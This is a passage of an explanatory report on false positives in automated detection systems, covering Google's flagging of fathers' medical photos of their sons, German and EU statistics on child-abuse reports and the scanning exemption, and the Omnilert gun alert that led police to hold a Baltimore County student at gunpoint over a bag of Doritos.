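The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital privacy, warns that filters could block life drawing, breastfeeding support and medical pictures meant for a doctor. Many of these would be context errors. If a 15-year-old photographs a rash on her chest for a doctor, the filter may correctly detect a bare breast but still block a legitimate medical picture. Adults could avoid the problem by proving their age, but those who can't or don't want to would face the same restrictions as children.

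HarmBlock does not send its results to anyone, so a wrong flag shouldn't lead to a report or a closed account, as has happened to parents over family photographs stored online. But this also means no moderator can look at the picture and reverse the decision, as Facebook did with the onions. SafeToNet invites users to report mistakes through a form, which may improve a later version but won't recover the photograph.

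In November 2026 the Conservative peer John Nash and the Labour MP Jess Phillips led a cross-party call for a filter on every phone and tablet, including adults', to block child abuse images. According to *Großbritannien plant verpflichtende Bildkontrolle auf Handys*, the proposals leave open how reliable the detection would have to be and what should happen after a mistake.

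## Google's family photographs and the scanning of private messages

HarmBlock's mistakes stay on the phone, but Google scans photographs that people store on its servers and reports suspected child abuse to the authorities. In 2021 it reported two American fathers who had photographed their sons' infections for a doctor.

### Photographs for a doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler was in pain and photographed the boy's swollen groin. Gizmodo's *Google Flagged Parents’ Photos of Sick Children as Sexual Abuse*, which retells a New York Times investigation, gives only the father's first name, Mark. Because of the pandemic, his wife booked an emergency video appointment for the next morning, and a nurse asked for photographs beforehand. Mark's wife texted them from his phone to her own and uploaded them to the clinic's messaging system. The doctor prescribed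 antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

Google had copies too, probably because Mark's Android phone backed up his photographs automatically. Two days after he took them, Google disabled his account over "harmful content" that it said might be illegal. Google rejected his appeal.

Google also reported the photographs to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit. US law requires companies to tell NCMEC about any suspected abuse material they find out about, and NCMEC passes the reports on to police forces around the world. The San Francisco police served Google with search warrants for everything in Mark's account, including his messages, internet searches and location data. The police concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark heard about the investigation ten months after the photographs, when it was already over. He sent Google the police report,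 but Google still refused to restore his account.

He lost his emails, his contacts and the record of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile provider. Without the number and the email address, he couldn't receive the security codes for his accounts with other companies.

The second father, Cassio, of Houston, Texas, had taken photographs of his son's infection because a paediatrician asked for them. His phone backed them up to Google Photos, and he also sent them to his wife through a Google messaging service. Google closed his account while the couple were buying a house. The Houston police cleared him as well. According to EFF, Google accused the two men within a day of each other, which could be a coincidence or could point to a fault in the software or the review at that time, but two cases are too few to tell.

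### What the software and the reviewers got wrong

The software correctly detected a naked child in the photographs. The error was one of context, because the software could not detect that a parent had taken them for a doctor.

A classifier almost certainly flagged both fathers' photographs. Gizmodo names PhotoDNA as Google's screening tool, but PhotoDNA checks pictures against a list of known ones, and Mark's could not have been on it because he had just taken them. Accidental matches for two fathers in two days are very unlikely. Google told Gizmodo that it used both hash matching and artificial intelligence.

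In October 2022, about two months after the story appeared, Jasper (2022) described Google's process in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*. Jasper writes that a trained specialist checks every new picture that the AI flags before Google reports it. If Google already worked this way in February 2021, somebody looked at Mark's photographs and judged them to be abuse. According to EFF, Google employees then went through his whole collection of family photographs, which evidently didn't change their minds.

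A reviewer who sees only a close-up of a child's genitals may have no way of knowing why somebody took it. The nurse's request, the upload to the clinic and the prescription would have shown the reason, but none of them was in the picture. Google's other safeguards don't help much. Its reviewers consult paediatricians so that they can recognise pictures taken for medical advice. Its software is supposed to ignore harmless scenes such as a child in the bath or the garden, but a photograph of an infection looks more like the material the classifier is meant to find than like a bath scene.

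The police could look at the circumstances because they had warrants, which gave them access to Mark's messages and movements. The check that cleared him was therefore also the most intrusive one. EFF points out that a search like this could also turn up evidence of something unrelated that nobody had suspected the parent of, such as drug use.

Google's original report can reasonably be defended, because the picture might have shown abuse and wrongly dismissing it might have left a child with an abuser. That reasoning doesn't justify Google's refusal to reopen the account, because by then Mark had supplied the missing context and the police had confirmed it.

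Jasper promised more detailed reasons for suspensions and an appeals process in which users could submit documents from independent professionals or the police. Mark had already submitted a police document, and Google had turned him down.

### How many other parents there might be

EFF guesses that Google could have wrongly accused hundreds or thousands of people. According to Jasper's figures, Google sent NCMEC more than a million reports and suspended about 270,000 accounts in the first half of 2022. About 90% of the imagery it reported matched known abuse material, and the remaining 10% or so was new.

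If the same share applied to suspensions, Google would have closed about 27,000 accounts in those six months over new pictures. If reviewers had wrongly confirmed 1 in 1,000 of those cases, 27 people would have lost their accounts by mistake. At an error rate of 1 in 100, the number would have been 270. Google has not published the real error rate.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) includes figures on appeals for messaging and email services in the EU. In 2023, Google received 297 appeals against suspensions over suspected abuse and restored 10 accounts. In 2024, it received 216 and restored 19. The Commission could not draw conclusions from these numbers because the companies did not explain why they had restored accounts.

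The two fathers' cases are unusually well documented because police forces investigated them and found no crime. A complaint about an account closure in 2025 or 2026 would need similar evidence to count as a false positive, but usually only the company has the flagged picture and the record of the review. The Commission's figures stop at the end of 2024, so they don't cover these later complaints.

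One well-documented wrong accusation from 2025 involved no classifier. Meister (2026), in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist*, describes a notice from Germany's federal police, the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), demanding that the web hosting company Flokinet remove two videos as child pornography. One showed the composer Hans Zimmer at work on a film score, and the other was a song by a Spanish opera singer. Flokinet didn't store the videos, which were on YouTube.

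The BKA told Meister that it automatically collects links from criminal platforms and asks providers to delete the linked material. Some of those links can point to legal material. Nobody seems to have opened these two before the notice went out, and better image recognition would have made no difference. The BKA withdrew the notice only after Meister asked about it.

### What the German police figures count

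NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly all from companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The BKA receives those that concern Germany, and its staff check whether each one describes a crime. It received 205,728 reports in 2024, of which 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law, according to the German interior ministry's press release *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025).

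| Period | NCMEC reports to the BKA | Criminally relevant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 180,287 | 89,336 | 49.6% |
| 2024 | 205,728 | 106,353 | 51.7% |
| 2025 | 220,141 | over 100,000 | over 45% |
| January to May 2026 | 91,242 | about 55,000 | about 60% |

The 2023 figure for relevant reports comes from the Deutscher Bundestag (2025), and the rounded 2025 figure comes from the BKA's *Keine Entwarnung*. The other totals and the 2026 figures come from official replies reproduced in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik. In 2025 the BKA also received 1,403 reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, bringing the year's total to 221,544.

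In 2024, 99,375 reports were not criminally relevant. The Netzpolitik article and Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, both call about half of the reports false, but this does not mean that a classifier is wrong half the time.

Some of these reports are correct but describe something that isn't a crime in Germany. NCMEC also collects reports of adults approaching children online for sex, and it received 1.4 million such reports in 2025. taz's *Sexuelle Gewalt gegen Kinder* explains that this is a crime in Germany only if the child is under 14. An American company could correctly report a man for grooming a 15-year-old, and the BKA would have to file the report as not relevant. The report might not contain a picture. Sweden also told the Commission that not all the reports it receives describe crimes under Swedish law.

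Many other reports don't come from classifiers. Most of the imagery Google reports comes from hash matches, and the BKA notes that companies also pass on user complaints and material found in moderated forums. If a user mistakes a young-looking adult for a child and complains about the picture, software may have played no part in the error.

The relevant share also probably doesn't measure software quality. It rose from 53% in January 2026 to 67% in February and was back at 54% in May. Classifiers don't improve and deteriorate that quickly, but the mix of reports can easily change from month to month.

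Not everyone in the relevant half deserves suspicion either. The 2,300 cases that prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia dropped came from reports about hijacked accounts. The BKA would probably count such reports as relevant because the material itself is illegal.

The critics still have a point about privacy because, whatever the cause, companies sent the German police nearly 100,000 reports in one year about content that was not criminal there, and some of it must have been intimate. The police figures also don't show how many of the relevant reports were useful. In September 2026, the far-right party AfD asked in a parliamentary question, *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum* (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026), how many of the 106,353 relevant reports had led to investigations, searches or convictions. Denmark publishes a partial answer for its own reports. It received 10,918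 in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases, though several reports can concern the same person.

### The companies' own error rates

EU law requires companies that scan private messages to report their errors. Five companies did so for 2023 and 2024, including Yubo, a social app for young people. The European Commission had asked for separate figures for each technology, but the companies gave figures that combined the technologies, and they calculated them differently.

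| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the company counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | a hash match that a reviewer rejected |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | an item that Meta acted on and later restored |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | a restriction reversed after an appeal |
| Microsoft | no figure | no figure | too little data, according to the company |
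| Yubo | 20% | 13% | an automatic flag on which moderators took no action |

All of these figures relate to precision, not to the false positive rate. Google's 0.54% means about 1 in 180 hash matches was wrong. LinkedIn calculated its 0% by dividing zero by zero.

The pictures Google flagged in error probably were on the list, but the reviewers did not consider them illegal. Accidental matches between unrelated pictures are a less likely explanation. If Google's hashes have PhotoDNA's estimated error rate of 1 in 50 billion, 10 accidental matches would require some 500 billion scanned pictures, which is implausible for one company's messaging services in the EU. An older figure from LinkedIn suggests that reviewers can often disagree with the list. EFF reports that LinkedIn matched files from 75 accounts to known abuse material in the second half of 2021, and that a manual check confirmed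 only 31 of the cases.

The quality of the list therefore matters as much as the hash. NCMEC's analysts look at a picture at least three times before they add it, and Google checks each hash again before using it.

Meta's method counts only the errors that users appeal and Meta admits. In 2024 users appealed about 5% of its decisions, and Meta reversed 2.3% of those it reconsidered. If Meta was wrong equally often in the decisions that users didn't appeal, it would have made about 35,000 errors instead of 1,800. The true number is probably lower than 35,000, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but some innocent users will have given up or never tried.

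The flagging of Mark's photographs would not count as an error under either company's method. A Google reviewer apparently confirmed the flag, and Google never restored the account. Both methods measure errors against the company's own final decision, so they can't detect a mistake that the company stands by.

A larger gap in Google's figures is that the error rate covers only hash matching, although the company told the Commission that it also used AI to find new abuse material. The 1,824 items that Google reported as abuse in 2024 equal the 1,834 hash matches minus the 10 errors, so either the AI found nothing new in these services that year or Google left out the AI's results.

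Yubo's percentages include new material, but 3,742 of its 4,484 cases in 2024 concerned grooming, which mostly involves text. None of the five companies published an error rate for new pictures alone, and there are no figures for the kind of software that flagged the two fathers.

### Known and new pictures at the scale of a messaging service

For new material, the Commission relies on a claim by the American non-profit Thorn that its classifier can run at 99% precision. The Commission describes this as "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate", but that rate doesn't follow from the precision. By the precision formula, both figures can be true only if at least 9% of the scanned pictures show abuse.

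Abuse material makes up a tiny share of what people send in private messages. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or roughly 1 in 370,000. At PhotoDNA's estimated false-match rate, hash matching that many items each year would be expected to produce about one accidental match every five years.

A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 9.6 million of the same items. If the items also included 26,000 new abuse pictures and the classifier found every one, there would be about 370 wrong flags for each right one. Even with ten times as many new abuse pictures, only about 1 flag in 38 would be right. At the 5 to 7% false positive rate of the German prosecutors' research classifiers, there would be hundreds of millions of wrong flags.

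Companies could have people check the flags before reporting anyone, as Google says it does. At the British rate of 200 pictures an hour, checking 9.6 million flags would take 48,000 hours, about a year's work for 30 people. A company as large as Microsoft could afford that. The harder problems are that strangers would look at millions of harmless private pictures, and that reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly confirmed 1 in 1,000, the company would send about 9,600 false reports a year.

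These numbers are only illustrations, because companies can choose a stricter threshold and accept more misses.

Both sides in the debate have confused different measures of error. EFF turned an EU commissioner's statement that the scanners were more than 90% accurate into a warning of "a false positive rate of 'above 90%'", which would mean the software flagged nearly every harmless message.

### The EU exemption

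The EU's ePrivacy Directive forbids companies to monitor private messages without the users' consent. In 2021 the EU temporarily exempted services such as webmail and chat, so that companies could search for child abuse if they wished. It extended the exemption once, until 3 April 2026.

On 11 March 2026 the European Parliament supported another extension, until August 2027, by 458 votes to 103 with 63 abstentions, as reported in ABC Color's *El PE prorroga hasta 2027 la exención de privacidad* (2026). Parliament wanted much narrower rules, however. Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026) lists the conditions:

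- companies could look only for known abuse material, or for material that users or recognised organisations had flagged
- they could target only users or groups whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected of involvement
- end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read, would be exempt from scanning

The Council, which represents the member states, did not agree to these changes. Parliament then voted against an extension, and the exemption lapsed on 3 April.

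The Council sent the proposal back to Parliament with an end date of 3 April 2028. At second reading, Parliament needs an absolute majority of all its members, which was 360 votes, to reject or amend the Council's text. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs amend surveillance rules, online abuse detection faces stalled progress*, 314 members voted on 9 July to reject the text, 46 fewer than needed, while 276 voted against rejecting it and 17 abstained.

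Parliament amended the text to exclude end-to-end encrypted communications. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) confirms that Parliament adopted amendments that day and describes the result as a more limited exemption. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026), published on 23 July, reports that the member states then adopted the exemption until 2028, excluding encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal.

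It is less clear whether companies may still search for new abuse pictures. Punto Informatico's *Chat Control* reports that Parliament also passed an amendment against searching for material that nobody had detected before. The Brussels Times, Pala's *European Parliament backs narrower privacy exemption for online child abuse detection* (2026) and Euronews's summary of the final rules mention only encryption. If Punto Informatico is right and the amendment survived, the exemption permits hash matching but not using classifiers to find new abuse pictures in private messages.

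The encryption clause changes little in practice. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, called it symbolic because companies don't scan encrypted messages. NCMEC attributes part of the fall in its reports to services that have moved to encryption and stopped scanning. Chat, messaging and email services accounted for about 1 million of its reports about the EU in 2022 and 344,000 in 2024.

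### What happened while the exemption was suspended

The BKA had warned that reports would fall drastically without the exemption. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would keep scanning on other legal grounds, so the lapse cannot reliably show what happens when scanning stops.

The BKA received an average of about 20,500 reports a month from January to March 2026 and about 15,000 a month in April and May. This fall of roughly a quarter is larger than the "slight" decline Netzpolitik described but much smaller than the collapse some people had feared. In June the BKA told Netzpolitik that the numbers often vary widely and that it could not establish a specific link with the end of the exemption. But in July its president, Holger Münch, said the lapse had opened a gap in detection. Two months of figures are not enough to decide between these views.

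### The case for scanning and the scientists' objections

Münch argues mainly that the German police would otherwise not hear about a large number of crimes. NCMEC sent the BKA over 100,000 criminally relevant reports in 2025, whereas European companies send it only about 2,000 reports a year. Münch blames European law for the difference, though it must also matter that most of the largest platforms are American. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, Münch says that 75% of the leads currently allow the police to identify a suspect.

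Child-protection organisations stress that some reports concern a child in danger at that moment. NCMEC passed on more than 53,000 urgent reports in 2025. Known abuse images also continue to harm the people in them. NCMEC has received images of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years, and platforms can use hash matching to remove such copies quickly.

The strongest reason to use classifiers is that they can find new pictures. A picture already on a list may be decades old, while a new one may show a child who is still being abused. Jasper makes this argument on Google's behalf.

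The Commission concludes that scanning contributes significantly to protecting children, but its evidence is incomplete. Most countries couldn't separate children identified through company reports from those identified in other ways. Austria could, and counted 6 children in 2024, when it received 18,276 reports. This count may understate the benefit, because a report from Austria can help to find a child in another country. The Commission writes that the data are insufficient to say definitively whether the exemption is proportionate, although it sees no sign that the exemption is disproportionate.

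More than 800 scientists and researchers objected in an open letter to the European Parliament. According to Help Net Security, they argued that current systems can't reliably detect known or new abuse material among hundreds of millions of users, and that false positives and misses are common.

The available figures don't support the claim about false positives for known material, at least when nobody is trying to fool the software. Google's reviewers rejected about 1 in 180 hash matches, and accidental matches appear to be extremely rare. The scientists' claim about misses is better supported, since hash matching can miss a copy that someone has altered enough.

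Their objection is much stronger for new material. The companies that want to use classifiers on private messages have the data to measure the errors but have not published them. The San Francisco and Houston cases show that human reviewers, whom defenders of scanning can cite as a safeguard, don't always catch the mistakes. Nobody outside a company can judge whether the benefit of scanning outweighs the harm until the company publishes how often its classifier flags harmless family photographs and how often its reviewers agree with it.

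The two sides are closer on known material than they appear. Parliament's position in March would have allowed hash matching under strict conditions. The BDK, a German detectives' union, called the lapse of the exemption a real gap but rejects a law that would force companies to scan messages, which it says would seriously restrict the right to confidential communication. Parliament and the Council agreed on most points of the permanent rules in the first half of 2026 but were still negotiating in July. Netzpolitik reported in June that compulsory scanning was one possibility.

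## Kenwood High School: a gun alert over a bag of chips

On 20 October 2025, software connected to the security cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook something in the hand of Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, for a gun. He had been eating Doritos. School and police officials cancelled the alert within two minutes, but officers still arrived 19 minutes after the alert and pointed guns at him.

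### From a video frame to an alert

A gun detector has to find a small object in a wide scene. Programs for this task, called object detectors, score many parts of the picture separately, whereas a nudity classifier can give the whole picture one score.

Video consists of still pictures called frames. In each frame, a typical detector scores thousands of rectangles of different sizes and positions for categories such as "person" and "gun". It discards the rectangles that score below the threshold. Several of the remaining ones usually cover the same object, so it keeps the one with the highest score. The result is a box around part of the frame, with a label such as "gun, 0.9". Some systems also wait until the object has appeared in several frames, so that a brief reflection doesn't set off an alert.

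Guns often take up very little of the frame. If a camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and shows a scene 30 metres across, each metre gets 64 pixels. A 20-centimetre pistol is about 13 pixels long, and a hand may cover half of it. The detector has to classify the object from the remaining six or seven pixels and the hand, arm and clothes around them.

Baltimore County's public schools use Gun Detect, made by the Virginia company Omnilert. The district introduced it in 2023 and had it in every school by spring 2024, connected to more than 7,000 existing cameras. The software searches frames for people and the objects around them, according to The Banner, a Maryland news outlet. According to Matthews's *What is Omnilalert?* (2026), alerts above the threshold first go to Omnilert's own monitoring staff, who forward those they approve to the school district with video and enlarged pictures of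 the suspected weapon.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the second check, in which trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety look at the alert and either validate or cancel it. If they validate it, the department calls the police. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

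The alert therefore reaches many people before the district has finished checking it. This could save time if there is a gun, but people outside the safety department also see pictures of a possible gunman before anyone in the department has decided whether the threat is real.

### The evening of 20 October 2025

The district and the police published a timeline eight days after the incident. The complaint in the students' lawsuit, filed in November 2026, adds details that no court has ruled on. The table combines the timeline with the complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

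| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 6:30 p.m. | Allen and three friends wait outside for a ride home after football practice | Complaint |
| 7:04 | Omnilert sends the alert | District |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police sergeant who works with schools review the alert and cancel it | District; the complaint gives the officer's rank |
| 7:17 | The principal, Kate Smith, contacts the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct | District |
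| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school | Complaint |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | District |

The officers were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Allen had finished his snack and put the crumpled bag in his pocket. He says in WMAR-2 News' *'I don't think a chip bag should be mistaken for a gun'* that about eight police cars pulled up and that the officers pointed guns at him, told him to get on his knees and handcuffed him. The complaint describes at least six cars and, according to Simpson's (2026) *School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, eight officers, several with their guns drawn.

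The complaint alleges that police handcuffed and searched all four teenagers. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, which draws partly on body-camera footage, reports that officers detained all four but searched one. The officers found no gun, and one of them then showed Allen the picture from the alert.

Nobody was shot, but a month later Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had confronted him, according to his grandfather, Lamont Davis. Allen had already stopped waiting outside after practice. According to the complaint, the handcuffs hurt the students, and rumours spread at school that they had been armed.

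### Was it the bag or the hand?

Omnilert's spokesman, Blake Mitchell, blamed the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way Allen was holding it. Mitchell said the picture looked like a gun to most people, even once they knew it wasn't one. Omnilert refused to release it, citing its privacy policy. Allen, who had seen the picture, told The Banner it looked like a bag of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student* (2025) quotes him as saying he held the bag with "two hands and one finger out".

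Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving several complaints about the software. In its November 2025 report, quoted by The Banner, the office found that Omnilert "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat" and that the alert was based on the movement of the student's hand, "including its position and angle". He was holding an unidentified item near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers at a slight angle. According to Matthews, the Inspector General also mentioned the object's reflective properties.

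These explanations overlap more than the Inspector General's denial suggests. Both include how Allen held the object, and light reflecting off a shiny bag could account for the "lighting" in Omnilert's version. They differ most clearly on the bag's colour, which Omnilert names as a cause.

The hand could easily have contributed to the alert. Photographs of armed people usually show a gun in someone's hand, so a detector trained on them might learn to associate a certain grip with the label "gun". The grip would then be a shortcut, like the green hillside that a network labels as grazing sheep. But neither explanation includes a test like Gianluca Mauro's with the bra, in which he changed one thing at a time. Someone could photograph the same pose with an empty hand, a phone and a dull brown bag, and compare the detector's scores. Without such a test, the Inspector General's explanation is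 plausible but unproven.

The district had warned students not to bring objects that look like weapons to school. That warning does little to prevent false alerts if a student can set one off by holding an ordinary snack at the wrong angle.

According to the complaint, the software gave a 90% probability of a gun. A classifier's score is not necessarily the chance that its label is right, and the district's experience makes it doubtful that this one was. A person who sees "90%" beside a blurred picture may still trust the software more than their own eyes.

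### Why cancelling the alert didn't stop the police

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. According to the complaint, the system automatically sent the same people a cancellation notice. The police department therefore had both messages by about 7:06, and neither was the reason officers went to Kenwood.

The armed response began with a separate message from the principal. The complaint alleges that Smith opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, took a screenshot of Allen holding the bag and sent it to the school resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. Omnilert's notifications can show whether an alert is still active, but a screenshot doesn't change when somebody cancels the alert. The officers who went to the school had not seen the cancellation.

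Smith told investigators she had not seen it either. She had received the alert as a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The Inspector General found that zooming in on the student's hand on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". Smith said she noticed the message only after she had watched the video, tried to reach safety staff and spoken to police, who told her officers had cleared the school grounds.

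In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says that Smith overrode the cancellation and asks whether she had the authority to do so. "Overrode" implies that she knew about the cancellation, whereas the Inspector General says she missed it. The complaint's allegation that she did not acknowledge the notice is compatible with both accounts.

Under the procedure the district published on 28 October, Smith did not have that authority. The Department of School Safety decides whether an alert is valid and calls the police. But the district had been inconsistent about this. Its spokeswoman, Gboyinde Onijala, first said that Smith had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, then clarified within days that principals are expected to work directly with the central safety office. Given these differing accounts, it is not surprising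 that a principal was unsure what to do.

Smith wrote to parents the next day that the safety department had cancelled the alert after confirming there was no weapon. In the next sentence, she wrote that she had contacted the resource officer. She didn't clarify the sequence or explain why she had contacted the officer after the cancellation.

Investigators could not establish how well the district had trained its staff. The district said that principals and other administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but it supplied no attendance records. The Inspector General found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays an Ars Technica article, says that, according to the report, Smith had received no Omnilert training.

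UA.News also reports that Smith wrote to the resource officer that the object "might not" be a weapon. If so, her doubt didn't reach the officers, who were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. The complaint alleges that the officers had the picture of Allen with the chips but didn't examine it before drawing their guns.

Jason Stoddard runs school security in Charles County, another Maryland district that uses Omnilert. Alerts there go only to his security team, which reviews them before involving the police. "Principals are not security experts," Stoddard told The Banner. If a student seems to have a toy weapon, Stoddard can send the principal a picture and ask who the student is. This arrangement would probably have prevented the Kenwood response, because Smith would have had no alert to forward. But it requires the security team to be available whenever the cameras are running,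 and Baltimore County pointed out that it has far more students than Charles County.

The Inspector General recommended that Baltimore County train senior staff and police twice a year and review how many people receive alerts. The recommendations also called for staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. According to WMAR-2 News, the Inspector General warned in the report that the district loses control over the notifications once the police are involved. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November.

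### What the alert figures show

Omnilert has sent the district thousands of alerts since 2023. The Inspector General found that fewer than 1% of those forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police. A year later, the lawsuit and much of the news coverage presented this figure as an error rate. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* states that 99% of the alerts were false positives. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* attributes a similar claim to the Inspector General's report.

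The Inspector General counted alerts that needed the police, not alerts that showed a gun. Matthews points out that some of the others showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert for a realistic toy pistol, for example, may be correct even if staff are right not to call the police. Nobody has published how many alerts showed real guns, replicas or objects with no resemblance to a gun, so it is impossible to calculate the software's precision.

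Stoddard says that Charles County has had no false positives, although the alerts there are sometimes for toy weapons. Stoddard presumably counts those alerts as correct, but they would all be false by the lawsuit's method. Two districts with equally accurate software could therefore report false alarm rates of 0% and 99%.

The Inspector General also found that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects that the software initially flagged. If both findings apply to the same alerts, 10,000 initial flags would have led to these results:

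| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Objects the software flagged | 10,000 |
| Filtered out by Omnilert's monitoring | 9,600 |
| Forwarded to the school district | 400 |
| Requiring a call to the police | fewer than 4 |

Omnilert's monitoring team therefore removes most wrong or unimportant flags. The Kenwood alert was one of the few it let through. Mitchell said the team had verified it because the image "closely resembled a gun being held".

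Even accurate software can send mostly false alerts, because guns are rare even in a large school system. Baltimore County has about 111,000 students. Suppose they walk past the cameras a million times a day, and the software sends the district one false alert for every 100,000 harmless passes. That makes about 10 false alerts a day, or 200 in a month of 20 school days. If the cameras also catch one real gun that month, only about 0.5% of the alerts are right, although the software is wrong about only 0.001% of the harmless passes.

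Engel told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day, but did not break that figure down. Spread over 7,000 cameras, that would be one per camera about every 19 months. Such errors would be unusual at any one school, but the central safety staff would have to deal with them every day.

These numbers do not measure how often the software misses guns. To measure that, someone would have to carry guns past the cameras in a controlled test and count the alerts. In a separate lawsuit, a student alleges that Omnilert's software missed the gunman's weapon in a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025.

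### Did the system work as intended?

Both the district and Omnilert, the company that made the detection system, said it had worked as intended. Myriam Rogers, then the district's superintendent, said that "the program did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert so that people could check it. Omnilert said its system had detected a possible threat and sent it for human review.

This defence has some merit. The software can't identify an object in a student's hand with certainty, and the district's reviewers corrected its mistake within two minutes. Omnilert explained in 2026 that it sends anything that could be a gun to trained people because missing a real one is "the worst possible outcome". That is a reasonable argument for a low threshold, and the German investigators made a similar one about abuse images. But the checks after a gun alert need to be much more reliable,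 because a false alert can bring armed police to a group of teenagers, while an officer dismisses a wrongly flagged picture on a seized computer in seconds.

The defence also doesn't account for Omnilert's own reviewers, who approved the picture. Omnilert advertises that its AI "distinguishes guns from inert objects", such as mobile phones and hand tools, according to The New Republic. At Kenwood, both the AI and Omnilert's reviewers failed to do this. The district's reviewers judged the same alert correctly, which suggests that the picture was less convincing than Mitchell claimed, though the short video that came with the alert may have helped them.

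The notifications were also part of the system the county bought. Omnilert's monitoring staff and the district's reviewers both worked quickly, but a principal who enlarged a picture could still miss a cancellation, and one screenshot was enough to restart the response. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, had asked for a review. "When something really, really bad happens, you have multiple failure points," he told The Banner. After meeting both agencies, he praised their response and said they had shown examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes, but their joint statement did not describe any.

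By November 2026 Omnilert had changed its tone. It said that what happened to the students "should not have happened" and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It apologised for the fear they had experienced but did not say that the software or its monitoring team had made a mistake.

### The finding of no bias

Allen and his three friends are Black. Some complaints to the Inspector General claimed that the software targeted students of colour and disadvantaged students more than others. The investigation concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias", because the software analyses only a moving object, not a person's race or gender.

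That reasoning is weak, because a program can make more mistakes about one group without receiving any information about race or sex, as Leu and colleagues found when they tested nudity filters on pictures of women and men. A gun detector might also be worse at distinguishing a dark object from a dark-skinned hand in poor light. There is no public evidence that Omnilert's software has this problem, but ruling it out would require comparing false-alert rates for students with different skin tones in similar places and light. The published accounts of the investigation don't mention such a comparison.

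Davis still believes race played a part. He told WMAR-2 News that the system would ignore a white woman walking her dog on the school grounds but flag a Black person doing the same. He offered no figures, and one false alert can't show a pattern.

Davis also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police if the students had been white. Engel answered "Probably not" to a similar question. The Inspector General's finding about the software can't settle Davis's question, because a person decided to send the picture on. Even with an unbiased detector, a principal or a police officer could still treat Black teenagers as more dangerous, though the incident by itself doesn't prove that either did so here.

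### The students' lawsuit

On 17 November 2026, Allen and his friends sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its board of education, and individual school and police officials in the county's circuit court. They allege unreasonable searches and seizures, false imprisonment and negligence, among other things. Their lawyers include the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which blames the encounter on a technological error followed by a chain of human failures in *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026).

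According to the complaint, one officer told the students afterwards that "AI is not the best", and another thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". The resource officer allegedly texted Smith that it had been a bag of chips, with a laughing emoji, and Smith replied "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking". If the messages are genuine, they show how little the two understood of what had just happened to the students, but not what Smith knew at 7:17.

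The district and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit. Omnilert said that it was reviewing the complaint and would respond in court.

The students want damages and a court order. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the order would bar the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or similar products until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. It would not require the software to make fewer mistakes.

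## Other weapon detectors in schools: false alarms and missed weapons

On 9 December 2025, seven weeks after the Kenwood alert, a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown because software connected to its cameras had mistaken a clarinet for a gun. The software came from ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania company that competes with Omnilert. ZeroEyes' staff had reviewed the alert and passed it on, although the OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025) describes the lockdown as automatic.

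### A clarinet held like a rifle

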